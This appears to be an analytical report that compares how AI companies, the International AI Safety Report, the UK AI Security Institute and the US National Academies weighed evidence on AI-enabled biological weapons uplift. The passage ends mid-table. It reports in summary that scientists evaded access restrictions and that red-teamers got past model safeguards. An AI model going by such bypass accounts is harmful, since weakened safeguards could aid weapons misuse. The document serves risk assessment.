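### How Anthropic's decisions changed in 2026

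In September 2026 Anthropic replaced its earlier "could not rule out" position on novices with a stronger claim. It judged that Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities, meaning that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known weapon. This finding is still a judgement, and no published laboratory trial appears to have tested novices with a model of this generation.

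Anthropic's harder decision is now whether a model crosses CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it can do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of such weapons. In June Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had not crossed it, but also thought that the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A model can give experts substantial help without replacing them, so recording the decision only as a "no" would leave out the help that Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could give.

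Anthropic also handles uncertainty differently now. In 2025, doubt about whether a model had crossed the lower threshold was enough for the company to apply the stricter standard. In 2026, it judged that its models had not crossed the higher threshold but acknowledged doubt about that judgement. The policy it adopted in February 2026 made a broader change (see *Section 2*), putting less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on overall risk. A finding of "not crossed" under the new policy may therefore be less reassuring than "ruled out" would have been under the old one.

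The strictness of a model's safeguards is a poor guide to its capability. Anthropic releases each of its top models in two forms, Fable for the public and Mythos for vetted users. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that an older model, instead of Fable, answers requests on some sensitive topics. The company set these controls conservatively, and they affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

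Two months later, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). It wanted fewer false alarms and kept its restrictions on dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. The change shows that Anthropic had made its blocking more precise, and is not evidence that the underlying model was less capable than before.

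Fable 5.1 launched with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. For the next version, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes an expanded programme through which biomedical researchers can apply to use Mythos. An assessment of these models has to specify which form it covers, because the public and vetted researchers can get different help from the same model.

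### Reflection's comparison with other models

Reflection had fewer options when it released Beam in November 2026, because a developer can't monitor or withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. It judged Beam by marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what is already available, and rated its biological risk "Limited". That rating is for models that do not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models.

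Part of the evidence was the trial in which 20 novices used either Beam or Kimi K3 to plan a dangerous virological task. They had five hours, and an expert graded each plan against 14 weighted criteria. The ten Kimi users averaged 6.6 points and the ten Beam users 0.4, but eight Kimi users and nine Beam users scored zero.

One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total, while the other nine averaged about 1.1. If that person had used Beam and scored the same, the comparison would probably have favoured Kimi. The *Beam Model Technical Report* acknowledges that the difference between the groups was not statistically significant, yet calls it evidence of a slight safety advantage for Beam.

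Reflection also concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial can't support that conclusion, because nobody worked without AI for comparison. The low scores do suggest that most novices would get little usable help in five hours. But the person who scored 56 may matter more than the average, since an attack needs only one capable person. One high score among ten people is compatible with a true rate of high scorers from under 1% to about 45%.

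Beam's refusals may explain some of the difference. In a separate test of 398 high-risk biology requests, Beam refused 65%, while Kimi K3 refused at most 36%. A trial of Beam as released could therefore underestimate the help that a version without those refusals would give.

Besides this trial, Reflection's rating took into account benchmarks, refusals, outside testing and the practical barriers to making a weapon. Reflection found Beam's abilities similar to those of other open-weight models. That comparison can't show that the existing models are safe, and its baseline changes with every release, while OpenAI's is fixed at 2021.

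The contrast with the 2025 decisions arises mostly because the companies placed the burden of proof differently. Both had weak evidence, Anthropic of danger and Reflection about uplift, but Anthropic added safeguards because it could not show that they were unnecessary, while Reflection released its model because it found no sign of added risk. The different outcomes therefore do not show that Beam was much less capable than Opus 4.

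### Five cases of worrying use

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how some people used its models, whereas tests show what people could do with them. It covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five biological cases. The users in those five cases were all working scientists who had got round Anthropic's restrictions on who may use its models. Anthropic does not assert that any of them intended harm.

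Two cases involved gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger biological property.

| Research | What Claude did | What is known about its contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity, at a military institute | Safeguards blocked the grant application; Claude later helped to edit research documents | The project went beyond a proposal |
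| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Helped with planning, data analysis and writing over several weeks | Mainly clerical, because only Anthropic's weakest models would help |
| How orthopoxviruses (the smallpox family) evade immunity | Opus 5 drafted a full grant application in about an hour | Supplied the central hypothesis and the experimental design |
| Venom peptides as possible medicines | Helped to build a catalogue and a system for optimising the molecules | Not estimated |
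| Redesigning toxins under a national research programme | Helped with computer-based design and progress reports | Not estimated |

Anthropic's filters let most of the venom and toxin work through by design. The company built them to keep novices from making known weapons of catastrophic potential, but this work was meant to find new compounds that might become either medicines or poisons. Anthropic argues that filters can't reliably distinguish between the two purposes, and that it should offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to vetted users.

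### Intent, use and effect

The cases are strong evidence about use. They show scientists with real projects, some at state-linked institutions, working with AI over days or weeks. They also show that such people want these models enough to evade restrictions, which no benchmark or trial can show. The bird flu case also suggests that safeguards can limit the help people get, since the researcher had to rely on weaker models.

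The reported cases are much weaker evidence about intent. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar, told Gounder (2026, *Anthropic report*) that nobody could determine from the cases what connection, if any, the research had to a weapons programme. He would judge that by looking at each researcher's publications, the institution, its funding and any other evidence that the country has such a programme. All the pathogens circulate naturally, and armies study infectious diseases to protect their own troops.

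Scientists might have evaded the restrictions to keep their work secret, or might equally have wanted the same tools as their colleagues abroad. Wanting the same tools doesn't explain as easily why the researcher in the toxin case asked Claude to keep descriptions of the agents vague in progress reports, but that request still doesn't show what the work was for.

The cases are least informative about how much difference Claude made. Anthropic estimated how much Claude helped in the bird flu case, but nobody knows what any of these scientists would have achieved without it. Drafting the orthopoxvirus application in an hour probably saved a great deal of time, but a trained virologist could have written one unaided, and the application proposed weakening the virus. Even when Claude refused, the user may have found help elsewhere. Gounder points out that Anthropic did not disclose whether another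 company's model answered the chikungunya requests.

We also can't work out how common such use is, because Anthropic chose the cases for being notable. In a separate 30-day check of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Neither the cases nor the check covers people Anthropic failed to detect, people who used other companies' models, or people who ran open-weight models on their own computers.

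Anthropic treats the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers whose work could be misused are seeking out its models, a conclusion that fits what it observed. It does not treat them as evidence that biological threats aided by Claude are imminent.

The people in these cases also differ from those considered in most safety decisions. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 100 national security experts, who thought AI's main danger was in lowering the barrier for less-skilled people and states. None of the five cases involved a novice, so they don't show whether the experts are right about less-skilled people. They are more relevant to trained scientists, whom laboratory trials have not studied.

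Anthropic published the cases voluntarily and believes no other private company has released similar evidence about biological weapons. The absence of such reports from other developers is therefore very weak evidence that their models have not been used in the same way.

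## How the International AI Safety Report combined the evidence

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, has discussed biological uplift five times, in three editions and two shorter updates. In May 2024, its writers saw no clear evidence that AI helps attackers, but by February 2026 they called the evidence "mixed". They considered benchmarks, human trials and developers' reports, but did not state how much weight they gave each or what result would have changed their conclusion.

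### Five statements in 21 months

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*, published in May 2024, concluded that general-purpose AI posed no "clear current threat" in biology. The few available studies gave no clear evidence that AI helped malicious actors obtain pathogens more than the internet did, though the report considered future threats hard to rule out. This was a fair reading of the evidence, because RAND and OpenAI had published the first two controlled trials a few months earlier and neither had found a clear benefit.

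The interim report does not assess chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, citing too little scientific work on them. It evidently treats the evidence on biological weapons as enough to support a conclusion, but does not specify how much evidence is enough.

The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025), expressed more concern. In new tests, a model had sometimes produced better plans for making biological weapons than experts with internet access, and one company had raised its own rating of the risk from low to medium. Real attempts would still take considerable resources and expertise, according to the report. The new tests compared a model with experts, so they did not measure how much the model would help a person.

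The same edition judged the risk that AI would spread nuclear and radiological weapons to be lower because the materials are so hard to get. If the materials became easy to get, a reader would know how to revise that judgement. The statements on biology rarely link a conclusion to a fact in this way.

The first of the two updates, *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), followed on 15 October 2025 and described the biological risk in two different ways. According to the key points at the start of the chapter on risks, AI capabilities "are uplifting" biological threats. The main text is more cautious, stating that AI "could soon assist users to develop biological weapons" and that the evidence is "limited and contested".

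On the same day, the report's chair and two lead writers, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, wrote in an opinion article, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, that advanced models "could now assist" in developing such weapons. Depending on which of the three passages someone read, AI was already adding to the threat, might soon help develop these weapons, or might be able to help now. Australia's short summary, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025), lists three key findings, none about biology.

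The evidence in the October update best supports the cautious version. The update cites the finding that a model outperformed 94% of virologists at troubleshooting, along with AI-designed proteins, automated laboratories and developers' precautions. It describes no human trial, although it cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 four times and that card contains one. The update therefore uses the word "uplifting" without presenting any measurement of uplift.

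The opinion article sets out its reasoning more clearly. It points out that biological AI tools are spreading, that models can troubleshoot virology protocols at expert level, and that cloud laboratories can run experiments that used to require specialised skills. From this it concludes that models could now help to develop weapons. All three points concern what the technology can do, but the conclusion also depends on whether someone with harmful intentions could use it, which the article doesn't address.

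Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) covered safeguards and risk management in November's *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*. Citing the October update, they wrote that three developers had added protections because their tests could not rule out misuse for biological weapons. This summary omitted the October update's distinction between Anthropic and OpenAI, which had been unable to rule out danger, and Google DeepMind, which had found that its model's knowledge amounted to an early warning sign.

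The November update also reported that skilled attackers given ten attempts could get past safeguards about half the time. Trials of models without safeguards are therefore more relevant to real misuse than they would be if safeguards nearly always worked.

Bengio and colleagues published the second full edition of the International AI Safety Report in February 2026. Its Section 2.1.4, on biological and chemical risks, has the fullest discussion of uplift in the series.

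| Published | Conclusion on biological uplift | Main evidence | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | No clear evidence that AI helps more than the internet | A few studies | Future threats hard to assess |
| January 2025 | AI can sometimes plan better than experts, but practical barriers remain | A model compared with experts; one company's risk rating | No level given |
| October 2025 | AI is "uplifting" threats, or "could soon assist" | Benchmarks, biological tools, developers' precautions | "Limited and contested" evidence |
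| November 2025 | Three developers could not rule out misuse | The October update | No level given |
| February 2026 | Capabilities have improved; evidence of uplift is "mixed" | Benchmarks, three trials, developers' precautions | "Substantial uncertainty" |

None of these statements comes with a probability or a defined level of confidence. The October update did include one for cyber attacks, citing a forecast by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that AI would almost certainly make them more effective by 2027. The centre defines "almost certainly" as 95% to 100% confidence.

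### Tracing the claims to their sources

Readers can use the 2026 report's reference list to check where each claim comes from. An asterisk marks any source that an AI company published or most of whose authors work for one.

| Claim in section 2.1.4 | Sources | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Models match or beat experts on many benchmarks | Documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google; the Virology Capabilities Test paper | Tests of models working alone |
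| AI gives novices relevant information faster than web searches | Anthropic's Opus 4 system card | One company's testing |
| A "real-world uplift study" found substantial help | Anthropic's Opus 4 system card | A written trial using proxy tasks |
| Earlier trials found little or no effect | RAND and OpenAI, both 2024 | Written trials of older models |
| AI makes weapons development somewhat easier than the internet alone does | A 2024 report from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank | Expert argument |
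| Practical barriers are still a serious obstacle for novices | Peppin and colleagues; a book and an article from 2014 | Reviews and historical research |

The International AI Safety Report's phrase "real-world uplift study" is likely to mislead, because most readers would expect such a study to involve some practical work. The participants in Anthropic's trial spent up to two days writing plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and nobody tried to carry them out. The report does mention in the same sentence that the study used proxy tasks. It also seems to use "real-world" for any experiment that compares people with and without AI, as opposed to a test of the model alone, and the phrase is accurate in that sense.

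Three sentences later, the International AI Safety Report uses the same phrase for a different kind of experiment. It mentions that the Frontier Model Forum had helped to fund "an additional uplift study" of "real-world novice uplift", whose results had not yet been reported. That study was Active Site's trial, in which novices worked in a laboratory for eight weeks. The first study tested planning and the second tested manual work, but a reader would expect from the wording that the second repeated the first.

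The section describes Anthropic's result as "substantial assistance" but omits the ratio of 2.53 and the group sizes of 8 to 10 people. It twice gives the 94% figure from the Virology Capabilities Test, which no novice took. That figure is the most precise number in the discussion of general-purpose AI.

The International AI Safety Report notes in its discussion of the earlier trials that "these studies" had small samples and possibly unrepresentative participants. This seems to refer to the RAND and OpenAI trials. But the criticism applies more strongly to Anthropic's trial, which was smaller than both RAND's main comparison (36 people) and OpenAI's trial (100 people). Later in the section, the report says more generally that larger studies are needed, which partly makes up for this apparent omission.

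Two of the sources on practical barriers date from 2014, long before anyone could ask a chatbot for help. They study why weapons programmes have found it so hard to acquire expertise. That history is still relevant, but it can't show how much of the difficulty AI removes. The International AI Safety Report warns that the 2024 trials quickly became outdated but gives no such warning about these older works.

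### One document cited eight times

Section 2.1.4 cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 eight times. The citations support several different kinds of claim:

- Anthropic added safeguards because it could not rule out danger (twice).
- Models can give instructions and help with troubleshooting.
- Novices can find and make sense of information faster with AI than with web searches.
- People with AI did much better in an uplift trial.
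- Benchmark scores have risen over time.
- Trials and benchmarks together suggest that AI helps substantially more than the internet.
- Developers have tested chemical risks less than biological ones.

The International AI Safety Report presents a benchmark trend, a human trial and a company's precautions as if they were separate reasons for concern. Readers have to look up reference 33, a system card, to learn that one company chose the tests, ran them or paid for them, and then based its decision about precautions on the results. Citing a system card many times is reasonable, because it usually contains the results of many separate tests.

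Counting a company's precautions as separate evidence can greatly change a reader's judgement. Suppose someone starts with even odds that a model would seriously help novices, and thinks a high benchmark score, a positive trial and the company's precautions each double those odds. Together, the three would raise the odds to 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. But if the company took precautions because of the other two results, its decision adds no new evidence, and the odds should be 4 to 1, or 80%. Counting the decision separately would cut the reader's doubt almost in half, from 20% to 11%.

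Even 4 to 1 may be too high, because the benchmark and the trial aren't fully independent. For instance, a mistake in how Anthropic set up the model could have affected both.

Other parts of the section also depend heavily on company sources. Five of the seven sources for the claim that AI can help with the steps of making a weapon carry an asterisk, as do all four sources for the chart of benchmark scores. The asterisks are a strength of the report, since few official documents make this reliance so easy to see. But the International AI Safety Report doesn't explain whether it gave the marked sources less weight.

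### What "mixed" could mean

The International AI Safety Report introduces its discussion of trials with a heading that says capabilities have improved but evidence of real-world uplift is "mixed". The evidence is mixed in that one trial found a large effect and two found little or none. But the three trials tested different models, and there are two quite different ways to interpret their results.

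If the older trials still count, the evidence conflicts and "mixed" is a good description. If they are outdated, as the writers suggest, the only evidence on current models is one small trial with a positive result, so "positive but thin" would be more accurate.

The 2026 report uses both interpretations. The heading treats the older trials as relevant, but the summary of recent developments, two pages later, sets them aside and concludes that "controlled studies and new benchmarks" suggest AI can provide substantially more help than the internet alone. Although the summary refers to "studies" in the plural, the section describes only one controlled trial with that result.

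The International AI Safety Report discounts the older trials because the chart of benchmark scores shows that models have improved greatly since 2024. This is the section's clearest example of using one kind of evidence to decide how much another should count. The reasoning is sound, since a trial of a 2023 model is weak evidence about a 2025 model that answers far more questions correctly.

Higher scores show that the older trials may understate what AI can do now, but not by how much, because people don't always benefit from a model's knowledge. The chart also plots the best score that any model had achieved by each date, so its lines can never go down. This is a sensible way to track the most capable models, but it is less informative about the model that a particular person might use.

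Elsewhere in the section, the report weighs the evidence mostly through the order of its sentences and a few cautious words. It typically describes a capability, then adds "however" and an obstacle or a gap in the evidence. It uses phrases such as "somewhat easier" and "substantial uncertainty" without defining them. Each sentence is defensible, but readers can't tell from the text whether the conclusion would still hold if Anthropic's trial turned out to be flawed.

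### What reaches the summaries

The executive summary of the 2026 report is all that many policymakers will read of its more than 200 pages. It has three sentences on biological and chemical risks, and none of them mentions a human trial. The first describes the information AI can provide, the second covers developers' precautions, and the third says it is difficult to tell how far material barriers still hold people back.

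The box of key points at the start of section 2.1.4 has a similar gap. It includes the 94% figure, the developers' precautions and the difficulty of running uplift studies, but no results from the uplift studies that have been run.

The report mentions developers' precautions at least seven times, however, including in the list of key developments, the executive summary and the introduction. It therefore gives the most prominence to the evidence that adds least, because a company's decision to take precautions mostly reflects test results that the report already covers.

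The precautions are worth mentioning because they are important and easy to explain, and they show that companies took the risk seriously enough to accept some disadvantage. The summary also accurately states that the companies could not rule out the danger, without claiming that they had found it. But readers who see only the summary could easily take the companies' caution as the main evidence for uplift.

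### The trial that reported two weeks later

The International AI Safety Report used evidence published before December 2025. Active Site ran its laboratory trial in summer 2025 but published its main result, which was null, about two weeks after the report came out.

The writers could not have cited the trial's result because it had not yet been published. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, was among the report's many informal reviewers, but the cut-off applied to published work, and the writers were right to keep to it. They also told readers that the trial was under way, which many reports would not have done.

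The International AI Safety Report said larger studies were needed to confirm that AI helps substantially more than the internet. Active Site's trial, with 153 participants, was larger than any of the three trials the report cited, and it didn't confirm this. But it tested laboratory work instead of planning, and it could have missed a moderate benefit. The report did not explain what the result would mean for its conclusion, so readers who want to update that conclusion have to judge for themselves how much these limitations matter.

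The word "mixed" doesn't help with that decision because it would fit almost any result. It would have been just as accurate if the trial had found a large benefit.

Anthropic published its virology trial of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, just before the cut-off, but section 2.1.4 doesn't mention it. The UK AI Security Institute, whose staff help to run the report's secretariat, published its trial of protocol writing on 18 December, just too late to include. That trial found a large benefit for non-experts, so the cut-off excluded strong evidence in both directions.

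### The UN panel

The February 2026 edition appears to be the series' latest statement on biological uplift. A separate body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, covering AI's benefits and risks across seven areas, from science and health to security and human rights. The report's main warning is that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities.

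The Jerusalem Post's *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science* reports that AI "could be exploited" for biological threats, whereas people already use it to produce misinformation. This distinguishes present from possible harm more clearly than the October update did, but the warning doesn't indicate how much AI would contribute to a biological threat.

Agreement between the two bodies would also be weaker evidence than it might seem. Bengio chairs the safety report and issued a joint message with the journalist Maria Ressa when the UN panel's report came out. Both bodies also review other people's research, so they are likely to rely on many of the same studies. The UN panel plans to produce its next annual report in time for a May 2027 meeting in New York.

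### The case for this approach

More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 report, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. People with very different views can agree that evidence is "mixed" much more easily than they can agree on numerical weights, such as counting a trial with ten people per group half as much as a benchmark. A report that used such weights might never be published, or might lose the broad support that makes governments take it seriously.

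This argument has some merit, but the report's rules weaken it. The writing team had full discretion over the content and used reviewers' comments only where it thought appropriate. The report also states that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of any particular contributor or government. The writers could therefore have explained their own weighting, or described how the experts disagreed, without seeking everyone's approval.

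Rapid AI progress is another reason to be cautious about numbers. Bengio and his co-writers published two updates in 2025 because, they wrote in their opinion article, the field was moving too fast for a single annual report. Any precise estimate of uplift made in January would probably have been wrong by the autumn. If the writers had explained why a written trial counts for less than a laboratory trial, that explanation would have stayed useful for longer, because readers could have applied it to every later study.

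The International AI Safety Report can't weigh evidence that governments have classified or companies have withheld, so a precise conclusion based only on public studies might give a false impression of completeness. This is a good reason for wide margins of uncertainty, but it doesn't explain why the report treats the public studies inconsistently.

The International AI Safety Report's greatest strength is its candour about gaps in the evidence, which have a separate passage in Section 2.1.4. The report acknowledges that studies of actual weapons development are rare, that companies report their results in varying detail, and that tests usually examine one AI tool at a time when an attacker might combine several. A reader who takes these warnings seriously is unlikely to be too confident that AI does or doesn't help people develop biological weapons.

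A numerical estimate could have been worse. Righetti's model of epidemic risk, which does state its assumptions, produced a range whose upper end is nearly a hundred times its lower end. If an official international report had published the middle of such a range, newspapers and ministers would probably have repeated that figure and ignored the rest.

But the writers had options besides a single number and an undefined word. The 2026 report's chapter on future capabilities included forecasts that the writers developed with the Forecasting Research Institute, so that policymakers could see a range of possible outcomes. The same institute had asked 77 people to predict the results of Active Site's trial. A similar exercise for section 2.1.4 could have shown how much experts disagreed about biological uplift and which results would change their minds.

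## How UK and US government assessments combined the evidence

The UK AI Security Institute runs its own benchmarks, human trials and red-teaming, so it has full access to its evidence. The International AI Safety Report had to rely heavily on what companies chose to publish. In December 2025 the institute concluded that AI is eroding some of the barriers that limit risky biology to specialists. Nine months earlier, a committee of the US National Academies had reached a less alarming conclusion, but the committee was mostly answering a different question.

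### The UK institute's results in 2024 and 2025

The UK institute (AISI) published its first technical results, *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, in May 2024. It tested five publicly available models on more than 600 questions about basic biology, advanced biology, advanced chemistry and the automation of laboratory work. Some questions were worded as a novice might ask them and contained misconceptions that a good answer had to correct.

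Most of the models did about as well as experts, who could search the web and spend up to an hour on each question. But only two experts answered the basic biology questions, and only three answered those on chemistry and on automation.

UK AISI concluded from this only that people could use models to obtain expert-level knowledge. It added that its work gave no assurance that any model was "safe" or "unsafe", and that human uplift trials were under way.

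| | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems tested | 5 | More than 30, over two years |
| Biology questions | Most models similar to experts | Best models up to 60% above experts |
| Protocols | No results | Models write feasible ones; the institute checked some in a laboratory |
| Human trials | Under way | A written trial with figures; laboratory studies without figures |
| Safeguards | Basic attacks worked on every model tested | Attacks worked on every system, but one took experts over seven hours |
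| Conclusion | Models can supply expert-level knowledge | Some barriers to risky research "are eroding" |

The institute's later conclusion is stronger and rests on more evidence. In 2024 the institute knew which questions models could answer, but not whether anyone could use the answers. By late 2025 its trial of protocol writing had shown that non-experts could use them.

### From question scores to eroding barriers

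Each biology result in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* addresses a doubt left open by the one before it. The order of the results therefore amounts to an argument, although the report never presents its reasoning that way.

High scores on questions show that models know the science, but not that they can do the work. The UK AI Security Institute therefore also tested AI agents, which can use software and carry out several steps by themselves. It asked them to design plasmids, the circular pieces of DNA that genetic engineers use routinely. Agents could find the right sequences in online databases but struggled to assemble a complete design. The institute nevertheless suggests that AI might cut this work from weeks to days. It gives no measurement for this estimate, and a user would still have to finish the part that agents got wrong.

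The protocols, some of which worked in a laboratory, come next, along with the trial in which non-experts used AI to write them. A good protocol can still fail in practice, so the last group of tests covers troubleshooting, first from written descriptions and then from photographs.

Together, these results are better evidence than a list of benchmark scores, and they don't depend on companies' accounts of their own tests. But they are less independent than they look. The troubleshooting questions are a subset of the question sets behind the knowledge scores, so those two results are partly based on the same answers. The photograph tasks build on the protocol tasks. If the institute misjudged which skills matter, or if its automated graders were too generous, several results would be wrong at once.

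In the chapter's introduction, before presenting any of these results, the institute concludes that barriers are eroding. It bases this conclusion on the claims that models are becoming more useful for research and that, without robust safeguards, their dual-use capabilities are available to everyone, including people who intend harm.

The institute's red-teamers got around the safeguards of every system they tested, but they are specialists, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer. Open-weight models are easier to misuse, and according to external data in the report, they are four to eight months behind the best proprietary models. A novice can therefore use capabilities from several months ago more easily than those of the newest, best-defended model.

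"Eroding" also indicates a decline without specifying its size. The evidence for that decline is good for knowledge and for protocol writing, where the institute has a controlled trial with a narrow interval. The evidence is much weaker for physical laboratory work, on which the institute published only two sentences.

### The unpublished laboratory studies

The UK AI Security Institute reports that in its internal studies "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have access to an AI model, and that participants who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. It presents this as evidence that models' troubleshooting ability helps people in practice.

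The report does not give the number of participants, their success rate or a definition of a novice, and it does not identify the tasks or models. It also does not indicate whether anyone attempted the tasks without AI. If 12 of 20 novices in a hypothetical study succeeded with AI, the institute's first sentence would be true whether 2 of 20 or 12 of 20 succeeded without it, but there would be evidence of uplift only if the number without AI were 2. In Active Site's trial, more than half of the control group grew human cells without AI, so novices' success alone does not show that AI helped.

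The second sentence doesn't fill the gap, because people who used the model more may have been more determined, or may have got further and so had more steps to ask about. Active Site looked for the same relationship in its own data, but the interval was too wide to be conclusive.

The institute's claim is therefore compatible with Active Site's null result, published about two months later. It could also describe a large effect that Active Site's participants, who had different tasks and models, didn't experience. An assessor who has only these two sentences should give them very little weight in either direction.

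The institute said in the report that it aimed to publish more of this work. As of late November 2026, UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, the index of its blog, listed no post about the novice studies. The two biology posts it listed from that autumn are about specialised biological tools. No published version of the results seems to have appeared in the 11 months after the claim, though they may have come out somewhere else.

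The institute withholds the details of high-risk tests to prevent misuse. But publishing the size of each group and the number who succeeded would not help an attacker, and Active Site published both.

The institute reports trying out selected AI-generated protocols in a real laboratory, which checks the scoring, not non-experts' ability to write protocols. Transformer made this evidence look more substantial by reporting that the institute had tested that ability in a real laboratory. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes the report as a "clear, authoritative picture" of what AI can and cannot do, and expects it to inform policy. The institute is more cautious, warning that its tests don't capture every factor that will determine AI's real-world effects, and that nobody should read the report as a forecast.

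### What the National Academies asked

The US study began with the 2023 executive order on AI, which called for a review of how AI might affect biological risks. The Department of Defense sponsored the study, according to its news release, *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025). The committee reviewed the scientific literature and heard from experts at three public meetings between August and October 2024. It used no classified information.

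The committee asked what AI-enabled biological tools make possible that would otherwise be impossible, and called this ΔAI ("delta AI"). ΔAI resembles biological uplift, but the committee estimated it by technical judgement. It had no trial to draw on, and the National Academies report notes a distinct lack of empirical studies of the risks from these tools.

The committee examined where AI helps by using a standard description of engineering biology as a cycle, in which researchers have an idea, design something, build it, test it and learn from the result. It found that AI tools help most with ideas and design, and also with learning from data. They help much less with building and testing, which take place in a laboratory.

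The report then points to a framework that the National Academies had developed in 2018 for judging threats from synthetic biology. It has four factors:

- how usable the technology is;
- how usable the product would be as a weapon, including production, delivery and the predictability of its effects;
- what expertise and resources an attacker would need;
- how well society could prevent or limit the harm.

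This structure is more explicit than the UK institute's or the International AI Safety Report's. An analyst can use it to show that a new tool changes one factor but not the others. However, the committee mainly assessed technical capability, and offered its findings as an input for anyone using the framework to do a full risk assessment. It did not weight the four factors or say how to combine them.

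### What biological design tools could and could not do

The committee considered three harmful applications, in increasing order of difficulty. The table gives its findings as of March 2025.

| Application | What the tools could do | What they could not do | Likely scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing toxins and other biomolecules | Design new ones and redesign known ones | Remove the need to make and test them | Local |
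| Making an existing pathogen more virulent | Model some specific features linked to virulence | Model the full biology accurately, partly for lack of data | Potentially epidemic, but limited by the tools |
| Designing a completely new virus | Nothing adequate | Produce a working design | Potentially pandemic, if it became possible |

The conclusion about viruses is based mainly on a lack of data linking their genetic sequences to how they behave. The protein model AlphaFold learned from about 200,000 structures that scientists had worked out by experiment over decades, but no comparable dataset exists for viruses. Researchers had deposited more than 15 million coronavirus sequences in one database, for example, but had measured the properties of only a small fraction of those variants.

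The committee's most persuasive example is gene therapy. Scientists have unusually good data on the harmless viruses that carry genes into patients' cells, and a strong medical reason to redesign them. Yet they still have to generate many candidates and narrow them down through repeated testing. If AI can't yet design these viruses in one step, it is unlikely to do better with viruses that scientists know much less about.

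The committee also appeals to chaos theory, suggesting that the evolution of a new virus might remain unpredictable even with the best AI. This argument is weaker, because being unable to forecast how a virus will evolve doesn't mean that designing a working one is impossible.

The National Academies report's main conclusion is that AI-enabled biological tools "currently cannot" be used to design and build new transmissible agents with epidemic or pandemic potential. The report states this categorically, without a probability or confidence level, but "currently" is an important qualification because the field is changing quickly.

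The committee recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which agencies decide in advance which developments should prompt a new assessment. For example, if a robust dataset linking viral sequences to the spread of disease became available, agencies should look for AI models that use it. If a model could predictably generate a new virus that can replicate, they should assess the risk of weapons development.

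No other official assessment discussed here comes as close to specifying in advance what evidence would change its conclusions. However, the strategy specifies only when agencies should reassess, not what they should conclude. The committee also left the thresholds for others to set, so words such as "predictably" have no agreed meaning.

### How far the two assessments disagree

The UK institute mostly asked whether general-purpose models help people with little training carry out known procedures, while the National Academies committee mostly asked whether specialised tools help skilled people design something new. Both bodies would be right if AI could do a great deal of the first and very little of the second.

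The committee deliberately excluded chatbots and cited the early RAND and OpenAI trials only to explain that they fell outside its scope. Its report is therefore not evidence that chatbots are harmless to biosecurity, just as the UK institute's question scores are not evidence that a design tool can produce a new virus. Fuller's news release reports the committee's conclusions without mentioning the exclusion, so readers could easily miss this limitation.

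The two bodies come closest to disagreeing about physical work. The committee called production a major bottleneck and found that biological tools do not affect it. The UK institute presented troubleshooting help as one of the ways AI is lowering barriers to laboratory work. These claims are compatible because chatbots can advise someone whose cells have died, which protein models can't do. But if chatbots make production easier, the bottleneck becomes a less reliable protection against designs that come from other tools.

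Timing also explains some of the difference in tone, since the committee finished gathering evidence in late 2024, about a year before the UK institute did.

### AI-designed viruses and coding agents

Two later developments bear on the committee's conclusions. The first came in September 2025, when King and colleagues at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using AI to design complete bacteriophage genomes. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses.

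This result makes the broadest form of the committee's claim, that no tool could design a virus, out of date, but the main conclusion still holds. The designs used a natural bacteriophage as a template, so they weren't new in the committee's strict sense of being designed without an existing example. The viruses infect bacteria, not people, and the researchers still had to build and test hundreds of candidates to find the few that worked. Sequence data were enough to design a simple virus that works, but predicting how a virus would spread among people or make them ill requires different data.

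The study also shows how hard the if-then strategy would be to apply. About 5% of the designs worked, but nobody has set a threshold for what success rate counts as "predictably" generating a virus. The strategy requires only a reassessment, and a cautious agency would treat this result as a reason for one.

The second development is the coding agent, an AI model that can write and run software over many hours. The committee thought that misusing biological tools required some expertise, and foresaw that agents might reduce the amount needed. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, argues that agents blur the line between chatbots and design tools because they can operate, adapt and help to build such tools for their users.

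The best test of this so far is *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), from the UK institute and SecureBio. In it, four AI agents without internet access tried to rebuild three published biological tools from a description. They received training data, 12 hours on a single graphics processor, and either the summary or the full text of the original paper. Each agent made three attempts at each tool under each condition, 72 in all.

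| Tool | Complexity score | Best agent's average, with full paper | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
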